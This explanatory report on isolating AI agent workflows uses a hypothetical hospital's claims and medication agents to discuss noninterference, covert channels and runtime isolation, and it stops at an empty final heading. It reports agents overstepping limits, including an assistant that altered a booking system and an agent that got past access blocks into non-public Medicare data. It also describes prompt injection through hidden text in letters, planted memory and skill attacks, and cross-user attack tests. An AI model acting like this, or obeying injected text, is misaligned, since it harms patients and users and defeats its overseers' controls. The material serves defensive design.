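# Execution isolation for AI agents and workflows: keeping a financial workflow from affecting a medical one

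## AI agents, workflows and how operating systems keep programs apart

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software functions that might look up a database record, send an email or run a command. A workflow is a series of steps that one or more agents carry out for a single business purpose, such as billing an insurer. Many organisations now run several workflows on the same machines, some of which move money while others affect people's health. Execution isolation means keeping such workflows apart while they run, so that a fault or an attack in one does not affect the others.

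Operating systems have kept ordinary programs from interfering with each other since the 1960s. An operating system is the software that divides a computer's processor, memory and storage among running programs, and it has well-tested ways to stop one program from damaging another. It is less clear how far those methods apply to agents, because an agent's next action depends on whatever text it has just read, whereas a conventional program follows its code.

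### A hospital group with two agents

A hypothetical hospital group runs two agents. Its claims agent reads treatment records and bills insurers, and its medication agent prepares discharge prescriptions for the medicines patients take home. Finance and medicine are separate domains, meaning groups of workflows, data and permissions that the organisation wants to keep apart. A wrong dose can kill a patient, whereas a wrong bill costs money and has to be corrected.

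Both agents use the same platform and share its physical machines and network, the language model server, the patient database, a document store, and the service that issues credentials (keys or tokens that prove what their holder may do).

The example is close to current practice. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing agents that can start prior authorizations, which are requests for an insurer's approval before treatment, and support discharge planning. It also cites an Imprivata survey of 250 US health care leaders, 72% of whom said staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells access-management software to hospitals, so it has an interest in this finding. When staff deploy agents without approval, the hospital may not know which agents it is running, and it can then hardly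 know what those agents share.

### One step of an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the runtime or, in much of the literature, the "harness", does everything else. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

Suppose a nurse types a request to the medication agent: prepare the discharge prescriptions for patient 4471. One step then goes as follows.

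1. The runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for this step. It includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any documents the runtime has selected, and the nurse's request.
2. The runtime sends the context to the model server, and the model generates its output.
3. That output is either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments, here a medication lookup for patient 4471.
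4. The runtime checks the call against its rules, runs the lookup and receives the result, a list of medicines.
5. The runtime adds the call and the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model.

The loop stops when the model answers without calling a tool. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers a single message. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence that enters the context early stays there until the runtime shortens the conversation, and can influence the model many steps later. When the text passes a size threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a smaller list of items that represents it.

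Codex also resends the whole conversation with every request instead of relying on the server to store it. At each step, the model has only its training and the text that the runtime has just supplied. Some of that text can be old. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a runtime whose opening prompt has a memory component that persists between sessions, so an error that an agent stores on Monday can appear in its context on Thursday.

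This makes the runtime the obvious place for enforcement. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model can generate a request to delete the patient database, but the database stays intact unless other software acts on the request. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits that production runtimes place on the loop, including step limits, cost ceilings and timeouts, as well as permission checks on what the agent may do.

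The organisation's own runtime does not receive every call before it runs, however. Anthropic executes web searches and a few other tools on its own servers, and usually reports them to the customer's code only after they have finished. Codex's sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and system functions the code inside it can reach, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Bolin points out that tools a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits. If a hospital connected a third-party billing tool this way, the sandbox would not contain it.

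### Why time-sharing computers needed processes

Early computers held one user program at a time, alongside a small library of operating-system routines, so there was no other program to protect. Programmers submitted jobs in batches and waited for the results. Corbató, Daggett and Daley estimated in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (1962) that each bug usually took several hours to eliminate, if not a whole day. To speed up debugging, they were testing a system at MIT that let several people use one computer at once through typewriters. A supervisor program ran each person's program for a short burst before moving to the next, ideally returning to everyone within about a fifth of a second.

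The first hardware problem on their list is that programs in memory together may interfere with each other or with the supervisor. This could also happen indirectly, if one user started an input device and the device then wrote its data into another user's program. They wanted hardware that protected memory, hardware that intercepted every input or output instruction from a user's program, and a clock that could interrupt a program when its turn was over. MIT's IBM 7090 computer had special modifications for these purposes.

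Before that hardware was in use, the group kept only one user's program in memory at a time and swapped the others out to magnetic tape. This isolated the programs very thoroughly, but it was slow. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of a widely used operating systems textbook, explains that swapping takes longer as memory gets larger, so designers preferred to leave several programs in memory and protect them from one another.

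Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, wrote that the original motivation for protection was to keep one user's "malice or error" from harming other users, and listed three forms of harm: destroying or changing someone's data, reading it without permission, and degrading the service they get. Lampson added that the same reasons apply to programs, and they apply to agents too. The claims agent could overwrite a medication list, read psychiatric notes that billing doesn't require, or send the model server so many requests that the medication agent has to wait while a patient sits in the discharge lounge.

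### How a process works

The operating system's answer is the process: a running program with its own memory, which other programs can reach only through the operating system.

Memory is a long row of numbered cells, and a program reads or writes a cell by giving its number, the address. In a process these addresses are virtual, meaning that the hardware translates each one before it touches the physical memory. The simplest form of translation gives each process one block of physical memory and applies a single rule:

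physical address = start of the block + virtual address, provided that the virtual address is smaller than the block's length.

Suppose the claims program's block starts at physical cell 50,000 and the medication program's at 90,000, and each block is 20,000 cells long. If both programs write to address 1000, the claims program's invoice amount goes to cell 51,000 and the medication program's dose goes to cell 91,000. If a bug makes the claims program use address 41,000, adding that to the start of its block would give cell 91,000, where the dose is stored. But 41,000 exceeds the block's length, so the hardware refuses the access and hands control to the operating system. Modern machines translate addresses for many small pieces of memory instead of one block, with the same effect.

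In *Introduction to Operating Systems*, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2020) show this on a real machine by running two copies of a small program that repeatedly adds one to a number in memory. Both copies print the same address for the number, yet each counts up from one without affecting the other.

This only works if a program cannot rewrite its own translation rule. The processor therefore has at least two modes. Only software in the privileged mode, which Lampson calls the supervisor state, can change the memory protection settings and operate devices directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in this mode, and everything else runs in user mode. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the process has permission and then either does the work or returns an error.

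The operating system gives each process its own private memory, but processes share the disk, because people often want several programs to work on the same file. Keeping files separate therefore depends on somebody setting the permissions correctly. If an administrator gives two agents access to the same folder, they can read each other's documents there, even if they run in separate processes and cannot read each other's memory by accident.

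Programs that have to cooperate do so through explicit channels. Lampson describes an idealised system in which processes share nothing and only send messages, and the system attaches the sender's identity to each message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot alter the first number, so the receiver can use it to decide what to accept. Lampson acknowledges that this system cannot stop a runaway process, which does not damage other processes' data but can keep wasting the machine's resources. Practical kernels can interrupt a process and end it.

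The kernel allows or denies a request based on which process makes it, regardless of the reason. If the medication agent's process has permission to read every patient's record, the kernel will allow any such read, even one prompted by a sentence in a stranger's letter. An agent's context is roughly like a process's memory, but no hardware separates the trustworthy text in the context from the rest.

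### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, a model wrongly follows text in a document or tool result as an instruction. For example, an insurer's letter might contain a line, in white type on a white page, telling the reader to attach the patient's full record to the reply. A clerk would not see the line, but the claims agent's runtime extracts all the text from the file and puts it in the model's context alongside the hospital's genuine instructions.

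The attacker needs no account on the hospital's systems and no access to the conversation between the agent and its user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that it is enough to be able to place content somewhere in the agent's environment, such as in a web page, an email, a document or a database record. Runtimes do mark where text comes from. In Codex, each item in the prompt has a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these roles are only guidance, which the model has to apply correctly every time, whereas hardware enforces a memory limit regardless of what the program does.

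Models have become much better at resisting these attacks, but results depend heavily on the setting. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation, all 200 attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases even with the safeguards on. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for two later models,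 notes a further improvement.

Two per cent is low, but a hospital group takes in outside text all day, including referral letters, insurers' replies and scanned forms, and an attacker can easily send another letter. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It seems prudent to assume that an injection will occasionally work, and to design the platform so that a hijacked claims agent cannot affect a prescription.

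### Error, attack and overreach

Prompt injection is only one way an agent can cause harm outside its own domain. Three sources of such harm are worth separating, because a barrier that works against one may fail against another.

Agents can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. The claims agent might confuse two patients with the same surname and write a billing note into the wrong record, where the medication agent later reads it. Brinsa recounts a case from an Ontario hospital in September 2024, when an AI note-taker joined an online meeting about liver patients through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. It transcribed the discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. Nobody had broken in. Every account and invitation worked as designed, but no system checked whether the access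 was still needed. Because such mistakes are not deliberate attempts to get around a barrier, even a simple barrier stops many of them if it is in the right place.

An outside attacker looks for weak points and can study the platform and try repeatedly. The attacker can use prompt injection or a stolen credential to enter through the workflow with the poorest defences, then try to reach a better-defended one. In the hospital group, the medication agent's safety therefore depends on how well the paths to it from the claims agent are secured.

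The remaining source is an agent that pursues its assigned task beyond its permissions, with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) highlighted an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. A case from June 2026 is closer to the hospital example. The AI Incident Database records that an OpenAI agent, while researching public spending on medicines, got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australian officials said it also wrote files to an internal server.

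An agent with a legitimate task, and often valid credentials, may try another route when one fails, much as an attacker would. Lampson's "malice or error" does not quite cover this behaviour. A rule that exists only in the prompt offers little protection here, because the model that should obey the rule also chooses the next action. Software that the model cannot alter has to enforce the rule, and it has to keep refusing when the same agent makes a different request for the same data.

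## What it means that one workflow cannot affect another

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition of noninterference, the property that one workflow cannot affect another. The definition depends only on what the protected workflow observes, so it doesn't require a list of forbidden operations, which nobody can be sure is complete. For example, a hospital's claims agent without permission to write prescriptions could still affect the medication agent by changing a field that the medication agent reads or by filling a disk that both use.

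One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. The users can be people or processes, so the definition covers agents. In the hospital, the test would be to take the full history of what the finance and medical users did, delete every financial action, and run the rest from the same starting point. For every possible history, the medical users must see the same outputs as they would with the financial actions included.

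### The formula and a worked history

Goguen and Meseguer model the system as a state machine. It begins in a fixed state, and each event consists of one user giving one command. The current state and the event together determine the next state, and the state determines what each user sees. For a history w, which is a sequence of events, let

- purge(w) be the same sequence without the finance users' events, and
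- see(u, w) be what user u sees once w has run.

Finance does not interfere with medicine if

see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w))

for every history w and every medical user u.

Suppose patient 4471 is a child who weighs 20 kg and needs a painkiller at 15 mg per kilogram. The platform keeps a single weight field that both agents may write, and the history has six events:

1. The medication agent enters the weight, 20.
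2. The claims agent reads the treatment codes.
3. The claims agent opens a claim.
4. The claims agent converts the weight to pounds for the insurer's form and saves 44 in the field.
5. The medication agent reads the weight.
6. The medication agent calculates the dose.

The purged history consists of events 1, 5 and 6. The medication agent gets a dose of 44 × 15 = 660 mg after the full history and 20 × 15 = 300 mg after the purged one. The outputs differ, so the financial workflow interferes with the medical one, even though the claims agent never accessed a prescription. If the claims agent had worked on its own copy of the weight, both histories would have given 300 mg.

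Passing the test on this one history would not establish noninterference, because the rule covers every history the system could produce. It also covers some effects that are easy to overlook. In an example from Goguen and Meseguer, one user may not interfere with another by creating or deleting a file. If the file did not exist at the start, the second user must always get the answer that it doesn't exist, whatever the first user has done since. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, describe processes that draw memory from a common pool. A process can infer how much memory the others are using from the responses to its own requests, which is enough to break strict isolation.

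### When the outputs are random

A language model normally chooses each piece of its output at random, with some choices much likelier than others. The medication agent may therefore word the same prescription differently on two runs even if finance does nothing at all. Identical outputs are the wrong requirement for such a system. The probabilistic version requires every possible sequence of medical outputs, o, to be equally likely with and without finance's actions:

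Pr[medicine sees o, given w] = Pr[medicine sees o, given purge(w)].

One workflow can affect another by changing only how likely each output is, so checking that the same outputs remain possible is not enough. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, describes a program that reads a secret number and publishes a 0 or a 1. It publishes 0 with probability 0.99 if the number is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Both outputs are possible in either case, but a single output is strong evidence of whether the number is even. In the hospital, the medication agent might refer 1% of prescriptions to a pharmacist when the claims agent is idle and 10% when it is busy. The possible outcomes are the same, but the pharmacist has ten times as many prescriptions to check when the claims agent is busy.

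An agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, so a definition of isolation has to account for inputs that depend on earlier outputs. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of a program that flips a coin, shows the result to a user who holds secrets, takes a bit from that user, and publishes whether the two match. If the user has to choose the bit before seeing the coin, the published result is as random as the coin. A user who sees the coin first can choose the published result, and so can send any message one bit at a time. Their definition therefore compares strategies, which are rules for choosing the next input from everything seen so far. In the formula above, w then stands for finance following any strategy, and purge(w) for finance doing nothing.

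Recent work has started to apply these definitions to language models. *AgentSecBench* (2026) treats an agent and its defences as a randomised function of trusted instructions and untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adapts probabilistic noninterference to programs that call a language model.

### Four kinds of effect

The definition covers several kinds of harm, and a design that prevents one of them may do nothing about another.

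| Effect | Example in the hospital group | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The claims agent learns from a shared log that a patient takes an antipsychotic | Finance sees something different when medicine's actions are deleted |
| Alteration | The converted weight turns a 300 mg dose into 660 mg | Medicine sees different content when finance's actions are deleted |
| Delay | A large billing run keeps the model server busy | Medicine sees the same content, but later |
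| Denial of service | Billing files fill the shared disk, so no prescription can be saved | Medicine never sees the output |

*Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) treats secrecy and integrity as two instances of noninterference. Secrecy requires that secrets not flow to public components, and integrity requires that untrusted components not influence trusted ones. *End-to-End Availability Policies and Noninterference* (Zheng and Myers) extends noninterference to availability, and counts an output as available if the system eventually produces it, correct or not. In one example, a program loops forever if its input is positive and otherwise passes the input on. Anyone who can alter the input can therefore cause a denial of service by making it positive.

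"Eventually" is too weak for a discharge lounge, where a prescription that arrives after the patient has gone home is of little use. Zheng and Myers handle timeliness in a separate extension, and the observers in O'Neill's model have no clock unless someone adds one. The definition catches delay only if the medical outputs include their arrival times. Even then, it compares the medical workflow's outputs with and without the financial workflow, so a medication agent that is always slow or always broken passes.

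### The requirement has a direction

The formula bars finance from affecting medicine but allows medicine to affect finance. The hospital needs this because an invoice depends on the patient's treatment. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated only if nothing flows in or out of it. They describe military secrecy as a one-way rule, under which people with low clearance may affect what people with high clearance see, but not the other way round. For the hospital, a more realistic aim than full isolation is a one-way rule that lets medicine affect finance and limits which parts of the record finance receives.

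One-way rules are easy to break by accident. If the medication agent sends a record to billing and waits for confirmation, a claims agent that never confirms can delay the prescription. The medication agent therefore has to send the record and continue without waiting. Some messages from finance are legitimate, such as an insurer's decision on a treatment, and the definition can allow them by exempting named commands from the purge.

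### Why correct permissions are not enough

It is tempting to think that an administrator who sets every permission correctly gets noninterference as a result. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, explains why this does not follow. Lampson imagines a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program. The permissions are correct, so the program can read only what the customer has granted. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing that data back to its owner. The argument against relying on permissions has four steps:

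1. A permission settles whether a process may perform an operation on an object, for example whether it may open a file.
2. A permitted operation can have side effects that another process notices.
3. The first process can decide when to perform the operation, and can base that decision on data it holds.
4. The other process can therefore learn something about the data, although neither of them has done anything without permission.

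Lampson's example of such a side effect is a file lock. Many systems stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it. Suppose a tool in the medical domain may read the hospital's price list, which finance may write. At an agreed moment, the tool opens the price list if a patient is pregnant and leaves it closed otherwise. A finance process then tries to write to the file, and whether it succeeds or gets a "busy" error gives it one bit of medical information without access to any medical record. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the pair can transmit any number of bits. In terms of the formula, deleting the medical tool's action changes the finance process's result from "busy" to "written".

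Lampson lists other routes. The program can encode data in the customer's bill, since the program's owner gets a copy. It can also vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, which another program can detect by watching how fast the system runs. This route is noisy, but error-correcting codes can get a message through slowly. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes like this one, which nobody meant to carry information. The term is now used more broadly and also covers the file lock.

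The second step is the one designers can do something about. Lampson suggests that if someone wants to write a file that a confined program is reading, the system could give the program a copy, so that the writer notices nothing. This works for that lock, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, rather than a bug.

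The third step requires a program that tries to leak information. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) assumes that every program on both sides is malicious and cooperating, because verifying every component is impractical. This assumption is more reasonable for hospital software than it once was, since a hidden line in a letter can hijack an AI agent. Delay and denial of service, though, require only the first two steps and can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, if a billing job locks the price list for an hour, the medical tool cannot open it during that time.

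### Can anyone achieve this on shared hardware?

A serious objection to noninterference is that no useful shared system satisfies it. Lampson called total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, "quite impractical", because it would forbid even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak information. Gray and Syverson concede that their definition doesn't apply to real systems, which are too complex to be both ideally secure and adequately functional.

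Timing is the hardest part of isolating one workflow from another. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When two processes share a cache, one can push out the other's data. The second process's next read then takes longer, and from the delay it can infer something about what the first has been doing. Memory protection does not prevent this, since neither process reads the other's memory. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have proved that it has no covert channels through stored data, but *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the proof does not model time. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the hardware that researchers tested lacked the mechanisms an operating system would need to close the timing channels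 completely.

The usual response is to accept some leakage and limit it. Lampson suggested this as a less demanding alternative, and Ge and colleagues measured how far leakage can be reduced. In one experiment, two processes took turns on the same processor core. The sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the receiver counted how often its reads missed the cache. Although the two had separate memory and separate portions of the cache, 0.79 bits leaked to the receiver every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. Full protection, which included giving each process its own copy of the kernel, reduced the leak to 0.0006 bits every 2 milliseconds, or about 0.3 bits per second. A medical note of 1,000 characters would take about 20 seconds to leak at the first rate and more than seven hours at the second.

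Dividing up the cache on the Intel processor slowed most of the test programs by less than 2%. But a channel through another cache on that processor still carried about 0.05 bits per use, which the researchers attribute to hardware that fetches data in advance. They also note that a sender could have used the first channel more efficiently with a better encoding, so the measured rates are not upper limits on what an attacker could extract.

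Bounding works well for disclosure, where a slow enough leak may not matter, but less well for the other effects. In the probabilistic version, a hospital could let finance's activity change the probability of any medical outcome by at most 0.001. That limit would be very strict for the wording of a discharge letter, but a hospital that discharges 200 patients a day could meet it and still see one extra wrong dose every five days. A better approach is to set a separate limit for each effect: no alteration at all, a maximum waiting time that holds however busy finance is, and a maximum leakage rate. The ban on alteration is realistic because it concerns stored data, which is what operating systems protect best. If the timing limits prove too hard to meet, the hospital can move the medication agent to its own machine. The agent would then no longer share a processor and cache with finance,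 but it would still share the network and any common services.

### The Change Healthcare attack

The Change Healthcare case from 2024 shows how far the definition helps when a financial system fails. The company, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance claims, payments, eligibility checks and pharmacy transactions. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and is involved with one in three US patient records.

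UnitedHealth's chief executive described the attack to the US Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). On 12 February, criminals used compromised credentials to enter a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication. They moved from system to system inside Change and copied data. Nine days later they launched ransomware that encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth did not yet know how the criminals had got in, so it immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres. Witty testified that this was "extremely disruptive" but right, and that there was no evidence that the attack had spread beyond Change.

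The effects reached patients anyway. The American Hospital Association, which represents US hospitals, sent a survey to all of them and received nearly 1,000 responses between 9 and 12 March. The results appeared in *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (American Hospital Association, 2024):

- 94% of the hospitals reported a financial impact, and more than half called it "significant or serious".
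- 82% reported an impact on cash flow. Of these, nearly 60% put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more, and more than a third said that it affected over half their revenue.
- 74% reported a direct impact on patient care.
- Nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' procedures, such as prior authorization.

Hospitals chose whether to respond, and those in trouble had more reason to, so the percentages may be too high for US hospitals as a whole. The association was also campaigning for its members at the time. "Impact on patient care" could mean anything from a late approval to a missed treatment, so the survey does not measure how many patients were harmed. It is still good evidence that losing a claims system affected care at hundreds of hospitals, since 74% of nearly 1,000 is more than 700.

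The attack on Change was clearly interference by the formula, because some patients would have been treated sooner without it. Cheney (2024) reported that Davis Health System, for example, performed fewer elective surgeries because the attack had disrupted prior authorizations. The route each effect took determines what isolation could have done about it.

The first route was the spread of the attack. If Witty's account is right, cutting the connections kept the malware out of hospitals and the rest of UnitedHealth. Better separation inside Change might have protected more systems. Pharmacies lost a service they used to process prescriptions, and it was 7 March before 99% of them could process claims again. If the pharmacy service had been in a separate domain from the systems behind the breached portal, the intruders would have had another barrier to get through. We can't tell from the testimony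 whether it would have held. UnitedHealth might have disconnected the pharmacy service anyway, because it did not know where the intruders were. To keep one domain running while another is under attack, an operator needs good grounds to believe that the barrier between them has held.

Prior authorization, by contrast, makes a medical workflow depend on a financial one when a hospital waits for an insurer's approval before it operates. A stronger barrier around Change would have made an outage less likely, but once Change was down, no barrier at the hospital could supply the missing approvals. The hospital needed another way to get them, or a rule for going ahead without them. In the American Hospital Association survey, 67% of hospitals said it was difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse, a company that passes claims between hospitals and insurers, and 81% had found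 their workarounds only somewhat successful.

Medical care also depended on money. In a later account, *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, the association reported that many providers drew on reserves or took out private loans to pay staff and buy medicines. This dependence runs through a hospital's bank account, which neither an operating system nor an agent's runtime controls. The hospital group could keep its claims agent completely separate from its medication agent and still run short of medicines if the claims agent stopped billing for long enough.

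## What has to be isolated in an agent: state, context and memory

An operating system can isolate a program because the program's working state is in one place, the memory of its process. An agent's state is more scattered. The runtime is usually an ordinary process, but it may serve many users and workflows at once, and much of what determines an agent's next action is stored in files and databases outside that process. If the hospital group runs its claims agent and its medication agent as two sessions of one runtime, both share a single process, and the operating system does not isolate them from each other.

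The hospital can use noninterference to find the right boundary. The financial workflow can change what the medication agent prescribes only by changing the model, the software around it, or text that reaches the agent's context. The hospital can list what it has to protect against alteration by tracing that text back to every place that stores it. To prevent disclosure, it also has to trace the text forward to every place the agent writes.

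### An inventory for the medication agent

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the context of one task from retained state, which is still available when the next task starts. The medication agent has both.

| State | What it holds | What could go wrong if finance shares it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Instructions, the nurse's request, the patient's record and the tool results so far | A billing note in the context changes a prescription |
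| Long-term memory | Notes the agent saved during earlier tasks | The agent follows a rule that a billing clerk set |
| Search index | Guidelines and letters, arranged so that the runtime can find passages by meaning | A search for dosing rules returns an insurer's payment rules |
| Files | Draft prescriptions, scanned letters and skills | The claims agent overwrites a draft |
| Task queue | Discharges waiting for the agent | Thousands of billing jobs delay a discharge |
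| Logs | Every request, tool call and result | Finance staff read psychiatric notes in a log |

Skills are written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with programs attached, and are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that plant harmful text in an agent's saved state and take effect during a later, unrelated request. Of the three kinds of state it compares (session context, memory and skills), skills were the most vulnerable overall. Models that resisted attacks within a single request were still vulnerable to these delayed attacks, so testing one request at a time can make an agent look safer than it is.

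Temporary state can also become permanent, because clearing the context doesn't remove what the agent has already saved from it. Isolation also has to cover other places where the agent can save data, not just the component that the vendor calls "memory". *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments on agents that researchers had given harmful goals. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, and when the researchers disabled the memory feature, some agents used shared files instead.

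### How far the comparison with an operating system goes

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) matches the parts of an agent to those of a conventional system. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, skills to programs, the context to a process's memory, and files to disk storage. The component that receives outside messages corresponds to the network interface, and the timers that start tasks correspond to the scheduler.

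In this mapping the model is the user. Their reason is that an operating system has to protect itself and its other users even when somebody has tricked one user into running a malicious program. Likewise, a runtime's protections should hold even when a document has misled the model.

The comparison is weakest where it matches context to memory. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there as code, a protection known as data execution prevention. Pirch and colleagues point out that a context has no equivalent protection, because current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

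Sharing a context is in one respect worse than sharing memory, because a model receives the whole context at every step, and any sentence in it can influence any decision. Suppose a claims agent and a medication agent share a context that contains the sentence "round all quantities to the nearest hundred". The medication agent might round a 330 mg dose to 300 mg. If two conventional programs shared all their memory, the same sentence would have no effect in most memory cells, because the medication program reads only the cells that its code refers to. If the program did read the sentence, say as part of a patient's address, it would print the sentence in the address. An attacker can do great damage through shared memory too, but usually has to find a specific flaw in a specific program, whereas a billing clerk could cause the dosing error by accident in a shared context.

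The same problem arises between the tools of a single agent. When a conventional script runs several programs, each one gets only the input that the script passes to it. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, every tool's results went into one context, where a faulty tool's output could influence all later calls. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, and checking the result before passing it on. They consider this feasible but found no agent that did it.

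### Attacks on four agent runtimes

Pirch and colleagues also tested how well existing runtimes isolate users from each other. They tested four open-source personal assistants that can handle a person's files, messages and online accounts: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Each was the most popular project of its type on GitHub, and they mostly kept the recommended default settings. They ran 16 attack scenarios up to three times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any run. Before every test, they restored the machine to the same saved state. Monitoring software in the operating system recorded events such as file changes, so the results did not depend only on what the agent reported.

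None of the four had process isolation, which keeps the state of different users, skills and tool calls apart. Five scenarios tested for this: reading another user's data, altering it, reading another skill's data, tampering with the agent's memory, and listing the agent's other users. Another five tested sandboxing, which protects the machine and the agent's own program and settings.

| Runtime | All attacks that succeeded (of 16) | Isolation attacks (of 5) | Sandboxing attacks (of 5) |
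| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| IronClaw | 7 (4 did not apply) | 3 (2 did not apply) | 1 |
| Nanobot | 7 (1 did not apply) | 3 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 1 |

One user could read another's data on all four systems. NemoClaw runs a copy of OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which stopped four of the five sandboxing attacks but none of the isolation attacks, because the sandbox surrounds the whole agent and all of its users share it. If a hospital put one shared runtime in a very strong sandbox, it would protect the machine but leave the claims and medication sessions exposed to each other.

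These are personal assistants, and a platform built for many departments may separate its sessions better. The results also don't show how often an attack would work, since an attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts. Most of the tests used one model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models, the results for IronClaw barely changed, while several attacks on OpenClaw failed. The one exception on reading another user's data was IronClaw with GPT-5.5, which retrieved the secret but returned only a redacted version. OpenClaw disclosed it with the same model. Better models may well refuse more of these requests, but even in the IronClaw case the runtime gave the model access to the secret, and only the model's redaction kept it from the attacker.

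### Separate contexts

The simplest remedy is to stop putting two agents' text into the same model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested this on a system that controls two robots. By default, one call received both robots' observations and chose actions for both. An injection planted in the first robot's observations affected the second robot in 60% of runs in one phase and 100% in another. Separate calls stopped the injection from spreading through the shared prompt, although the robots still shared a task list and memory. Separate calls did not protect a robot that read the injection itself. The percentages are very rough because each condition had only five runs.

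*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a whole system. It addresses assistants that load several outside applications into one context, where any of them can influence the others. IsolateGPT runs each application in its own process, with its own memory and its own model instance, and connects them through a mediator called the hub. The hub uses a model to plan which applications to use, but ordinary code handles every message, so an injected sentence cannot change how messages travel.

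Suppose the hospital set up its two agents this way, and a clerk asked for a bill that had to list the medicines dispensed to patient 4471.

1. The hub receives the request. Its planner picks the claims application and predicts that it will need help from the medication application.
2. The hub looks up any data the claims application needs, shows it to the clerk, and passes it on if the clerk agrees.
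3. The claims application's model makes its own plan and finds that it lacks the list of medicines. It cannot contact the medication application directly, so the code around it asks the hub for that function.
4. The hub returns the format for a request and its reply, for example a patient number in and a list of medicines out.
5. The claims application fills in the request. The hub compares it with its own earlier plan and asks the clerk for permission, with a warning if the plan had not predicted the request.
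6. The medication application receives the request in its own context, and its reply returns through the hub after another permission check.

The claims application never receives the rest of the medication application's context, and the medication application receives a patient number instead of the whole billing conversation. The format check works well for numbers and dates but cannot detect harmful instructions in free text, so Wu and colleagues ask the user to check such messages. Hospital agents often run unsupervised, so the hub would need fixed rules in place of a clerk's approval.

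A "model instance" here is a separate conversation with a model. The prototype used OpenAI's GPT-4 service throughout, so it separated what each instance read but did not give each application its own hardware.

The hub also keeps a memory of the user's interactions with every application. That makes sense for one person's assistant, but in a hospital it would put medical and financial text back into a single store, which the hub's planner reads. The hospital would do better to give each domain its own planner and memory and share only the message-handling code.

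### What IsolateGPT prevented and what it cost

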